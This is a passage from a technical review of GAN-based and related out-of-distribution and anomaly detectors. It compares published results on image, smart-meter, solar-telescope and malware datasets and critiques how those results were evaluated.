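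They also offer a proof that the false positive rate is proportional to the spread within classes divided by the distance between them. Both quantities describe only normal data, so the result must depend on assumptions about where OOD embeddings fall. An OOD input that the encoder maps onto a prototype will pass as normal, however far apart the prototypes are.

### Compressing normal data on the surface

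A developer without class labels can gather all the normal data in one part of the hypersphere's surface. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat et al., 2026) does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Training a standard VAE pulls its codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution. When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, nearly all samples from this distribution have a length close to $\sqrt{n}$, so they already lie close to the surface of a sphere. But they spread over the whole surface, which leaves no obvious place for anomalies.

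Ascarate and colleagues describe each code by its length and $n-1$ angles, much as latitude and longitude describe a place on Earth. Their loss pulls every angle towards the same pole. They calculate that reducing all the angles shrinks the occupied region much more than reducing just one. In 20 dimensions, reducing one small angle by 5% leaves 38% of the region's original size, while reducing all of them by 5% leaves about 0.006%.

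A smaller region is not enough by itself, because anomalies pass through the same encoder. If they moved towards the pole in the same way, the ranking by distance would not change. Whether they stay behind is a matter for experiment. Ascarate and colleagues tested images from a Mars rover and photographs of galaxies, using the average distance to the three nearest training examples as the score:

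| Nearest neighbours computed on | AUROC, Mars | FPR95, Mars | AUROC, galaxies | FPR95, galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.669 | 0.63 | 0.740 | 0.80 |
| Codes of a plain autoencoder | 0.681 | 0.64 | 0.754 | 0.72 |
| Codes of a standard VAE | 0.664 | 0.66 | 0.741 | 0.77 |
| VAE codes, one angle compressed | 0.712 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.82 |
| VAE codes, all angles compressed | 0.764 | 0.62 | 0.789 | 0.80 |

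The standard VAE does no better than raw pixels, although its codes lie near a sphere. Compression raises the AUROC on both datasets, and compressing all the angles works better than compressing one. But when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector still accepts 62% of the unusual Mars images and 80% of the unusual galaxies. On the galaxies, the plain autoencoder has a lower value of this error rate (FPR95) than any version of the VAE.

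The same idea works much better with class labels. Ascarate and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class its own pole. The FPR95, averaged over other datasets, was 0.202 when they compressed all the angles and 0.547 when they compressed only one.

### The sphere, adversarial training or the features

Placing data on the surface of a sphere explains little of these detectors' success, because methods that do so differ widely in accuracy. The better ones arrange the normal data on the surface more carefully. Other geometries can work too. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) places the classes in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin, and finds that OOD inputs land further from the known classes than they do in standard networks. In *Learning Multi-Manifold Embedding for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang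 and Chen (2024) train spherical and hyperbolic embeddings together, arguing that a single space can't capture every kind of OOD input.

The evidence that the features matter is stronger. When Huang and colleagues changed the starting network but kept the hypersphere, a nearly useless detector became a moderately good one. DN2, the nearest-neighbour detector by Bergman and colleagues, relies entirely on the features of a pretrained network. Its mean AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 is 0.925, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD.

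There is no comparable evidence for adversarial training. The wafer detector combined it with other changes, and Huang and colleagues tried no other kind of pretraining in the ownership test. Isolating its effect would require fitting a hypersphere in the same way to the features of a discriminator and to those of an equally large network trained on the same images without an adversary.

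## Generating outliers to train and test a classifier

Most of the detectors so far learned from normal data without class labels. A classifier learns from labeled data, and it must tell its known classes apart while giving low confidence to everything else. Its last layer usually applies the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores (logits) into probabilities that add up to 1. A food classifier that receives a selfie must therefore divide all the probability among foods. The simplest detector, often called the softmax baseline, flags an input if the highest of these probabilities is low. This works only if the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes when an input is unfamiliar, which ordinary training doesn't require. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) point to MNIST classifiers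 that assign 91% probability to a digit when they receive random noise.

Training the classifier on outliers as well can correct this, but any collection of real outliers omits most of the possible ones. Lee and colleagues therefore used a GAN to generate outliers.

### Training the classifier and the generator together

The classifier's loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log P(y\,|\,x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,P(\cdot\,|\,G(z))\big)\big]$$

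The first term is the usual loss for predicting the correct class $y$ of a normal image $x$. The second term, applied to generated samples, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every class the same probability, and the classifier's prediction. With four classes, this divergence is 2.08 for the confident prediction (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) but only 0.05 for the unsure prediction (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The weight $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts.

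Lee and colleagues wanted outliers close to the normal data, and a small experiment shows why. They trained a classifier on two Gaussian clusters in the plane plus 100 outliers. The classifier stayed overconfident in areas near the clusters when the outliers were scattered over a square 100 units wide. Shrinking the square to 40 units, with the same number of outliers, made the classifier confident at the clusters and unsure everywhere else, even far outside the square.

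The generator's loss is meant to find such nearby outliers automatically:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,P(\cdot\,|\,G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term of the generator's loss, from the original GAN, pulls samples towards the normal data, and the second pushes them away from regions where the classifier is confident. Together, the terms should place samples at the edge of the data, just as Fence GAN should place its samples around a single normal class. Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier. After training, the developer discards the GAN, so detection takes no longer than classification.

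A weakness of this design is that the classifier and the generator are both trained to lower the same divergence, so the generator learns to produce samples the classifier is already unsure about. It is not rewarded for finding outliers that the classifier confidently mistakes for a known class, although those would be the most useful for training the classifier.

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) found a related fault on two-dimensional data. After much tuning, the generated samples lay close to the normal data, but they left parts of the boundary uncovered and were too alike to improve detection. The paper attributes this to the loss, which rewards uncertain predictions but does not require samples all the way around the data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports the same gaps and proposes a different way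 to generate outliers, which covered the boundary better.

### Results, and an attempt to repeat them

Lee and colleagues tested a 13-layer network with two datasets as normal data.

| Normal data | OOD data | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, joint training | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.626 | 0.976 | 0.526 | 0.099 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 0.646 | 0.996 | 0.510 | 0.010 |
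| SVHN | LSUN | 0.618 | 0.996 | 0.537 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.466 | 0.668 | 0.863 | 0.746 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.396 | 0.720 | 0.864 | 0.650 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.407 | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.609 |

The gains are large, and classification accuracy hardly changed. But with CIFAR-10 as normal data, the baseline is worse than guessing, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs 40 methods under the same conditions, reports an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 for the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10. Its classifier was 95% accurate, compared with 80% for the one in the table. A better classifier alone may therefore improve detection more than the GAN did.

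Lee and colleagues also compared generated outliers with real ones. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with SVHN images of house numbers as outliers detected other SVHN images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. But this training lowered its AUROC on unfamiliar objects and scenes, from 0.396 to 0.318 on Tiny ImageNet and from 0.407 to 0.348 on LSUN. When SVHN was the normal data and CIFAR-10 images were the training outliers, detection was nearly perfect on every dataset, so varied outliers evidently transfer better than uniform ones.

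Assigning the outliers to a separate class, instead of training the classifier to spread its prediction evenly across the existing classes, performed even worse. With SVHN as the training outliers, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 0.052, so the detector misranked nearly every pair of in-distribution and outlier images. Another variant, which rewarded the generator for more varied samples, improved the AUROC on SVHN from 0.668 to 0.695 but worsened the FPR95 from 0.746 to 0.868.

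The joint method trains without real outliers, but Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune $\beta$, the learning rate and the batch size. They reported the best test result for each method.

Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022), in *UQGAN*, repeated the method without that help, choosing each network by its classification accuracy on normal images. They used half the classes of a dataset as normal data and pooled the other half with several unrelated datasets as OOD inputs. The joint method's AUROC was higher than the softmax baseline's by 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.010 on CIFAR-100, but lower by 0.015 on Tiny ImageNet. The classifier and datasets also differed from those in the original study, so tuning is not the only possible reason for the weaker results. Still, a developer without sample outliers should expect results closer to these than to those in the table above.

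### Unknown objects on the road

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) applied joint training to self-driving cars, where a classifier trained only on road users may label a deer as a car. Their normal data were image patches from two driving datasets, KITTI (cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians) and nuScenes (ten classes). Their OOD data were ImageNet photographs. The original GAN was unstable on these larger images, so they changed the architecture of both its networks.

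They also replaced the softmax score. After training, they average the logits of each class over the training images. For a new image with logits $x$, they take the class $c$ that the classifier predicts and compare $x$ with that class's average $\mu_c$ by cosine similarity:

$$\text{CosSim}(x,\mu_c) = \frac{x\cdot\mu_c}{\|x\|\,\|\mu_c\|}$$

A low value means that the logits form an unusual pattern for that class, even if one logit is much higher than the rest. The table gives the AUPR twice for each dataset, first with normal images as the positive class and then with OOD images.

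| Training | Score | KITTI, normal positive | KITTI, OOD positive | nuScenes, normal positive | nuScenes, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | softmax | 0.621 | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.817 |
| Ordinary | cosine | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.888 | 0.828 |
| With GAN | softmax | 0.790 | 0.947 | 0.750 | 0.906 |
| With GAN | cosine | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.879 |

The GAN improves all of these values, which is stronger evidence for joint training than Oberdiek and colleagues found. But with normal images as the positive class, changing the score helps more than adding the GAN. On nuScenes, the cosine score reaches 0.888 without a GAN, and adding one raises this by only 0.027.

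Nitsch and colleagues' main measure is AUPR with normal images as positive, and the combination scores highest on it for both datasets. With OOD images as positive, the softmax score does better. The researchers suspect this is because ImageNet itself contains cars and other known classes. The cosine score would rightly accept these images, but the test would count that as an error. They could not check this because the ImageNet test set has no public labels.

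The jointly trained classifier misclassified a horse-drawn carriage in Vienna as a car. The cosine score identified the carriage as out-of-distribution, but the softmax score did not. Such an object, photographed in traffic, is a more realistic test than the ImageNet photographs, which can differ from driving data in camera, framing and background as well as in content.

### From easy outliers to hard ones

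A generator of whole images must produce every pixel correctly, although the detector may need only a few properties of the image. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021) generate feature vectors instead. They take a trained classifier, keep its weights fixed and use the outputs of its second-to-last layer as features. They then train a GAN to generate such features for each class. Its discriminator $D(f,c)$ estimates whether a feature vector $f$ is a normal example of class $c$.

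Besides the generator's ordinary output, the discriminator learns to reject the following:

- Easy outliers. The method finds the lowest and highest value of each feature in a batch, draws random vectors between these limits and gives them random classes. Normal features occupy narrow regions, so most random vectors fall outside them. A few will not, and the loss therefore gives these examples a weight of 0.7.
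- Hard outliers. The method takes a vector from the generator and moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the discriminator's score. As the generator improves, these vectors start closer to the normal data.
- Normal features with the wrong class, such as those of a cat with the label "dog".

For a new image, the confidence is the classifier's highest probability multiplied by $D(f,c)$ for the predicted class. If the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.98 but the discriminator scores the pair 0.05, the product is 0.049 and the detector flags the image.

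With CIFAR-10 as normal data and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, the parts contributed as follows:

| Training of the discriminator | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminator, softmax baseline | 0.941 | 0.411 |
| GAN on features | 0.966 | 0.179 |
| With wrong classes | 0.966 | 0.093 |
| With easy and hard outliers | 0.967 | 0.081 |
| With all of these | 0.970 | 0.050 |

The plain GAN on features accounts for most of the reduction in FPR95. The additions cut the remaining errors by more than two thirds but barely change the AUROC, because they mainly affect the OOD images whose scores are close to those of normal images.

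Pei and colleagues always add the easy and hard outliers together, so the table can't show whether moving from easy to hard matters. They also chose the weight of 0.7 based on its results on this same pair of datasets. The FPR95 also fell on other pairs, where they kept the weight fixed. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, the FPR95 fell from 0.824 to 0.120, compared with 0.227 for the best competing method.

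The images may have made detection easier. Like Lee and colleagues, Pei and colleagues shrank Tiny ImageNet and LSUN to 32 by 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues exclude widely used resized copies of both datasets from their benchmark because visible artefacts make the copies trivial to detect.

### A separate boundary for each class

The softmax function can't express the difference between an input that could belong to either of two known classes and an input that belongs to neither. It gives both a probability of 0.5 per class. UQGAN, the method of Oberdiek and colleagues, replaces it with a separate yes-or-no output $q_y(x)$ for each class $y$, the estimated probability that $x$ belongs to that class. If the classes are equally common, dividing each output by the sum of all of them gives the class probabilities $p(y\,|\,x)$, and the score for being in-distribution is

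$$s(x) = \sum_y q_y(x)\,p(y\,|\,x)$$

Two invented classes show the effect:

| Input | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Class probabilities | $s(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of class 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.905 |
| Where the classes overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Unlike either class | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.020 |

Each classifier output needs counterexamples to learn which images to reject. Images of the other classes provide some, and a GAN provides the rest. Oberdiek and colleagues first train an autoencoder on the normal images. A Wasserstein GAN then learns to produce codes for a given class, and the autoencoder's decoder turns these into images. The generator's loss favours codes that the critic scores as close to the class but whose images the classifier rejects. In small latent spaces, another loss term spreads the generated codes in different directions around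 each real code. UQGAN thus surrounds each class separately, whereas Fence GAN spreads its samples around one centre.

The table shows AUROC when half of each dataset's classes are treated as normal data. GEN is an earlier detector that also trains a GAN on an autoencoder's codes. Dropout here means averaging several predictions, each made with different units of the network randomly switched off.

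| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.725 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Yes-or-no outputs, no generated images | 0.725 | 0.630 | 0.552 |
| GEN | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| UQGAN | 0.865 | 0.801 | 0.793 |
| UQGAN with dropout | 0.896 | 0.808 | 0.950 |

The yes-or-no outputs are no better than softmax until the training data includes generated images, so the gains of 0.14 to 0.24 come from those images. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose from 82.8% to 87.3%. It is less clear whether each class needs its own boundary, since GEN has no class-specific generator and comes within 0.03 of UQGAN on the two CIFAR datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, GEN beats UQGAN unless UQGAN uses dropout.

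Although UQGAN improved OOD detection, the plain version was worse than the softmax baseline at detecting misclassified examples from known classes on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.736 compared with 0.807.

### OpenGAN: real outliers, generated features and a validation set

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, return to the discriminator as the detector. They accept that a perfectly trained discriminator would be useless for this purpose, and propose three changes: train it on real outliers too, let it work on a classifier's features, and choose which version of it to keep with the help of real outliers. With $x$ for normal data, $o$ for real outliers and $D$ for the probability that an input is normal, the objective is

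$$\max_D\min_G\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{o}[\log(1-D(o))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Setting $\lambda_G$ to 0 removes the generator and leaves a classifier that separates normal data from real outliers. Setting $\lambda_o$ to 0 leaves an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0. They don't train it on real outliers, but they still use real outliers for model selection.

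Kong and Ramanan save the discriminator after every training epoch, run each saved version on a validation set of normal images and real outliers, and keep the one that best separates the two. Neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error worked. Some intermediate versions were very good, but the discriminator's success at rejecting generated samples did not show which ones.

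The first test randomly splits the classes of a single dataset into normal and anomalous classes, for instance six normal and four anomalous, and averages the AUROC over five such splits.

| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.977 | 0.886 | 0.757 | 0.577 |
| Nearest neighbour on features | 0.981 | 0.888 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| OpenGAN-0 on pixels | 0.987 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 0.795 |
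| OpenGAN-0 on features | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.907 |

These would be remarkable results for an ordinary discriminator. However, the AUROC was measured on the same validation set used to select the discriminator. If the saved versions reject different kinds of outlier, this procedure picks the version that happens to be best at rejecting the outliers in the test.

Selection also makes other detectors look better. Kong and Ramanan applied it to a bidirectional GAN, the design behind EGBAD, and the model's pixel reconstruction error scored 0.924 on CIFAR-10. The same model's discriminator still scored higher, at 0.968.

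### How much of OpenGAN's success comes from selection?

A second test is fairer. Tiny ImageNet is the normal data, and the outliers come from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST or Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. One of these four serves for training or selection and another for testing. The means below cover only the twelve combinations in which the two differ:

| Detector | Real outliers in training | Generated outliers | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
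|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier classifier | yes | no | 0.512 | 0.893 |
| OpenGAN-0 | no | yes | 0.944 | 0.980 |
| OpenGAN | yes | yes | 0.959 | 0.980 |

In these tests, selecting a model with one kind of outlier therefore also works for other kinds, at least on features. On pixels it can fail, as when the version of OpenGAN-0 selected using CIFAR-10 images scored 0.550 on MNIST. Generated outliers also help, because they keep the discriminator from learning only the one dataset of real outliers. The full OpenGAN did not need selection in this test, which used its last saved version.

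But much of the performance comes from the features. In a closely related comparison on the same datasets, Kong and Ramanan fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features without a GAN, and it averaged 0.945. Digits and street scenes also look very different from Tiny ImageNet's objects.

Their third test is harder because the unknown objects appear in the same images as the known ones. The detector has to find pixels in Cityscapes, such as those of a pushchair, that belong to none of the 19 known classes. OpenGAN-0 on features had an AUROC of 0.709, below the softmax baseline's 0.721, even though it was selected on a validation set with real outliers. Training on real outliers raised the AUROC to 0.861, and adding generated ones raised it only slightly more, to 0.885.

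Zhang and colleagues list OpenGAN among the methods whose developers tuned them on test samples. In their own benchmark, where the validation and test outliers belong to different classes, OpenGAN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.54, while the softmax baseline scored at least 0.88. The standard deviation of OpenGAN's AUROC over three training runs reached 0.16 on the easier OOD datasets. Their protocol still uses validation outliers to select the best saved version, so selection alone does not produce a reliable detector.

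This rerun conflicts with the 0.980 in the cross-dataset test. Differences in the data, the classifier or the implementation could be responsible, but nobody has published a test that varies them one at a time. Selection most likely makes an unusable discriminator usable when the validation outliers resemble the test outliers, or when the classifier's features already separate inliers from outliers. OpenGAN-0 is unreliable if neither condition holds. A developer who has enough real outliers to select a discriminator should probably train on some of them too.

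### Using GANs to build harder tests

A GAN can make outliers for testing as well as for training. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti et al., 2023) generates two kinds of image from a given training set: "near-OOD" images, which look like the training data but show something else, and "shifted" images, which look different but show the same kind of thing. Detectors that were almost perfect on standard benchmarks did much worse on these images. Models that did well on them also tended to do well on real OOD datasets, so the ranking of models was still informative.

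Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, search the latent space of a generative model for outliers that a detector accepts with the highest confidence. This search exposed weaknesses in leading detectors that fixed test sets had not revealed. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so a detector can score 0.99 and still accept every outlier of a particular kind.

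Results on real images confirm that high scores often reflect easy tests. Zhang and colleagues divide their OOD datasets into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, and the far group consists of digits, textures and scenes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as normal data, ASH was the best method on the far group, with an AUROC of 0.957, but its AUROC on the near group was 0.782. ASH alters the activations inside a trained classifier and needs no GAN. On CIFAR-10, it did much worse than the softmax baseline, and no method was best in every test.

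A pooled score can hide this difference. In UQGAN's Tiny ImageNet test, Oberdiek and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.59 against the 100 held-out classes and 0.99 against SVHN's house numbers. The held-out classes make up only about a tenth of the OOD images in that test and SVHN about half, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well UQGAN detects unfamiliar objects.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag shifted images. Mukhoti and colleagues count them as OOD, whereas Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is a known class. Zhang and colleagues also found that current detectors have great difficulty accepting such images while still rejecting unknown objects.

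### Outliers from diffusion models and from feature space

Newer work mostly generates outliers without a GAN. One approach samples them directly in a classifier's feature space. VOS, for example, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draws unlikely points from it, while NPOS avoids the Gaussian assumption. The other approach uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step.

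Zhang and colleagues tested a GAN, both feature-sampling methods and real outliers under one protocol. The values are AUROC, and OpenGAN uses real outliers only for selection:

| Source of outliers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, softmax baseline | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| GAN on features (OpenGAN) | 0.537 | 0.660 | 0.598 | 0.732 |
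| Feature sampling (VOS) | 0.877 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.910 |
| Feature sampling (NPOS) | 0.898 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.945 |
| Real images | 0.948 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

Sampled features are much safer than OpenGAN's generated ones in this comparison, but on the near groups they hardly improve on using no outliers. Real images help most there. Part of their advantage may come from their source, because the training outliers for the two CIFAR datasets came from ImageNet, as did Tiny ImageNet, which is in the near group of each. On the far group of ImageNet-200, real outliers made detection slightly worse.

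Feature sampling has faults similar to those of GANs. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that VOS tends to place outliers inside known classes, and that NPOS can produce outliers that bunch together and lack variety. Its method estimates how unusual each point in the feature space is and follows the gradient of that estimate to generate outliers. The resulting outliers are widely spread and avoid the known classes.

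Outliers in feature space also cannot be viewed. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina, 2025) notes that this makes a detector's failures hard to analyse, and uses a diffusion model to generate visible outliers for individual objects in an image. A person can then spot and remove any known class that appears among them by mistake.

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It selects the normal features closest to the border between two classes, pushes them across it and uses a diffusion model to turn the results into images. On CIFAR-100, this cut the average FPR95 by 29.64 percentage points, from the previous best method's 40.31% to about 10.7%. Pushing a cat's features across the border with dogs may simply produce a dog, but the result suggests that most of the images are useful outliers.

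*GOOD* (2025) generates outliers without further training of the generator. It uses a trained classifier to steer a pretrained diffusion model towards images that are improbable in pixel space or lie in sparse regions of the feature space. The paper acknowledges that the diffusion model's training limits how varied the outliers can be.

That dependence also complicates any comparison with GANs. Lee and colleagues' generator and UQGAN's are trained only on the normal data, whereas a pretrained diffusion model has also been trained on many other images. A lower error rate could come from that extra training data as much as from the way the model generates images. A fair test would require training a GAN and a diffusion model on the same images, using the same classifier with both, and choosing every setting without the test outliers.

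## GAN detectors compared with simpler and newer methods

Most published scores for GAN detectors come from the researchers who designed them, often alongside figures copied from earlier papers. In *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection*, Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues (2019) tried to compare the early methods fairly by implementing them in one code base and running them on the same data.

### Rerunning the early GAN detectors

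A later comparison reran EGBAD and GANomaly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KDD99, and GANomaly on CIFAR-10 as well. It left out AnoGAN because its 500 search steps per image would have taken too long. The results differed from those in the original papers. On KDD99, EGBAD reached an F1 of 0.949, slightly above the 0.937 that Zenati and colleagues had reported. GANomaly reached only 0.836, although it had beaten EGBAD on most of Akcay and colleagues' X-ray tests.

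In their rerun, Di Mattia and colleagues also found a mistake in the published EGBAD code, which lacked an activation function after the encoder's first layer. To their surprise, adding the function made the results worse. But they had also changed the test. For the corrected network, they selected the best version during training and then tested it separately. For the faulty one, they reported the score from the selection step, which is the best of many tries. The missing function may therefore have had little to do with the faulty network's better score.

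Their summary graphs have a similar bias, since they show the best result for each class from eight combinations of training loss and anomaly score for EGBAD and four for GANomaly. The study is a useful warning about how much these scores depend on the code and the selection procedure, but it doesn't establish which method is better.

### Electricity meters

Orvati Nia, Salehi and Peeples (2026), in *Evaluating GAN-LSTM for Smart Meter Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, applied AnoGAN's search to a year of hourly electricity readings from 406 buildings. Both networks of their GAN are built from LSTM layers, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. They trained on normal 60-hour windows from 200 buildings and tested on the other 206. They counted a test window as anomalous if it contained at least one anomalous hour.

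The comparison included Isolation Forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest, and a one-class SVM, which fits a boundary around the normal data. TAnoGAN is an earlier adaptation of AnoGAN for time series. The first row shows a trivial detector, added here for reference. Its values follow from the published precision and recall, which imply that about 45% of test windows were anomalous.

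| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every window | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| One-class SVM | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LSTM autoencoder with attention | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| TAnoGAN | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
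| GAN-LSTM | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The GAN-LSTM's lead in F1 is less decisive than it looks, because three of the baselines score lower than they would by flagging every window. Orvati Nia and colleagues chose the thresholds on labelled validation windows, and they could always have set one low enough to flag every window. The baselines' thresholds were evidently poorly suited to the test buildings.

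The GAN-LSTM's figures are also hard to reconcile. At its threshold, it detects 89% of anomalous windows and accepts 90% of normal ones. Those yes-or-no decisions alone would give an AUROC of 0.895, the average of the two rates, but the published AUROC for the full scores is 0.83. For both to be right, the anomalous window would have to score higher in only about 15% of the pairs of anomalous and normal windows on the same side of the threshold, where random ordering would give 50%. Orvati Nia and colleagues attribute the lower AUROC to borderline windows, but those alone would not push the ordering so far below chance. Until someone reruns the test, the GAN-LSTM's lead of 0.06 in AUROC over TAnoGAN is a safer estimate than its lead of 0.22 in F1.

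Even if the reported results are accurate, the detector would be hard to use where anomalies are rarer. If 2% of windows were anomalous, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.15. The method also scales each building's readings by their mean and standard deviation over the whole year, so as tested it can't score a building until the year is over.

### Images of the Sun

*H-Alpha Anomalyzer* (Khazaei, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares GANomaly with a much simpler detector that it introduces, which needs no neural network. The detector is designed to find useless images among those from a network of six telescopes that photographs the Sun every minute in the red light of hydrogen. Some images are useless because a cloud, a tree or an aeroplane got in the way or the telescope pointed slightly off.

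It divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and computes the average brightness $I$ of each. For every cell, training chooses a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ that best separate normal images from corrupt ones, using the statistic

$$S = |U - I| + |L - I|$$

If the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, $S$ is 0.2 for any brightness between them and rises to 0.8 for a brightness of 0.9. The detector flags the image if at least four cells have a high value. This works because the Sun is always in the same place in the image and each cell changes little between normal images.

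Khazaei and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 corrupt images, first with 200 normal images and then with 1,000:

| Method | Trained on corrupt images | Missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | False alarms, of 1,000 | F1, first test | F1, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANomaly | no | 17 | 3 | 23 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One-class SVM | no | 0 | 98 | 375 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| SVM | yes | 6 | 3 | 77 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
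| H-Alpha Anomalyzer | yes | 8 | 4 | 35 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

GANomaly trained on 700 normal images and no corrupt ones, yet it came close to two detectors trained on both. It performed far better than the one-class SVM, the only other detector in the comparison with the same kind of training data. These results are good evidence for GANomaly because they come from researchers promoting a different method.

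In the second test, the SVM's false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 7.7%, probably because the additional normal images came from later years than the training set. GANomaly's rose only to 2.3%, so it performed best on the newer images by this measure. Khazaei and colleagues present the test as one of class imbalance, but the share of normal images that a fixed detector flags does not depend on how many corrupt images accompany them.

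It also missed more corrupt images than any other model. About half of its misses were views blocked by nearby objects, and it was the only model that failed to recognise an off-centre Sun. The statistical detector can miss black and white static, which can average out to an ordinary grey.

The choice between GANomaly and the statistical detector depends on whether false alarms or missed corrupt images are worse. Nobody knows how often the telescopes produce corrupt images, but if one image in a hundred were corrupt, about 29% of GANomaly's alarms would be correct, compared with 22% of the statistical detector's. However, the statistical detector would miss half as many corrupt images, and it shows which cells caused the alarm.

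### Malware

*SAGEGAN*, the malware detector whose score combines reconstruction error with the discriminator's output, turns each program into a colour image. The red channel holds the program's bytes, arranged along a winding path that keeps neighbouring bytes close together. The green channel records how unusual it is in harmless programs for each byte to follow the one before it. The blue channel compares the randomness of the whole file with the average for harmless programs. The encoder converts the image into seven vectors, one for each stage of the generator.

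The GAN trained on 10,000 harmless programs. The test used 5,000 others and malware from 214 families. The best version of SAGEGAN and eight other GANs scored as follows, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malware caught and the share of harmless programs accepted:

| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAGEGAN | 0.898 | 0.882 |
| ECBiGAN | 0.864 | 0.831 |
| GANomaly | 0.847 | 0.809 |
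| Hierarchical GAN | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| BigGAN | 0.779 | 0.709 |
| Wasserstein GAN with slope penalty | 0.739 | 0.704 |
| DCGAN | 0.726 | 0.697 |
| Original GAN | 0.625 | 0.639 |

The three best detectors all have an encoder, which fits the earlier evidence that a GAN needs additions to work as a detector. But every detector in the table is a GAN, so the comparison can't show whether GANs are better than other methods. *SAGEGAN* compares its results with a one-class SVM's AUROC of 0.89, but that figure comes from another study, which used different programs.

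The harmless programs and the malware came from different collections, so a detector might partly learn to recognise the collection. A second test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Without retraining, SAGEGAN reached an AUROC of 0.990 on malware from the same collection as the harmless programs, and 0.992 and 0.926 on two other malware collections. On the last of these, DIKE, balanced accuracy was only 0.845, so the threshold transferred less well than the ranking. The researchers caution that the two collections with near-perfect scores may be easier.

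### Refining the code after training

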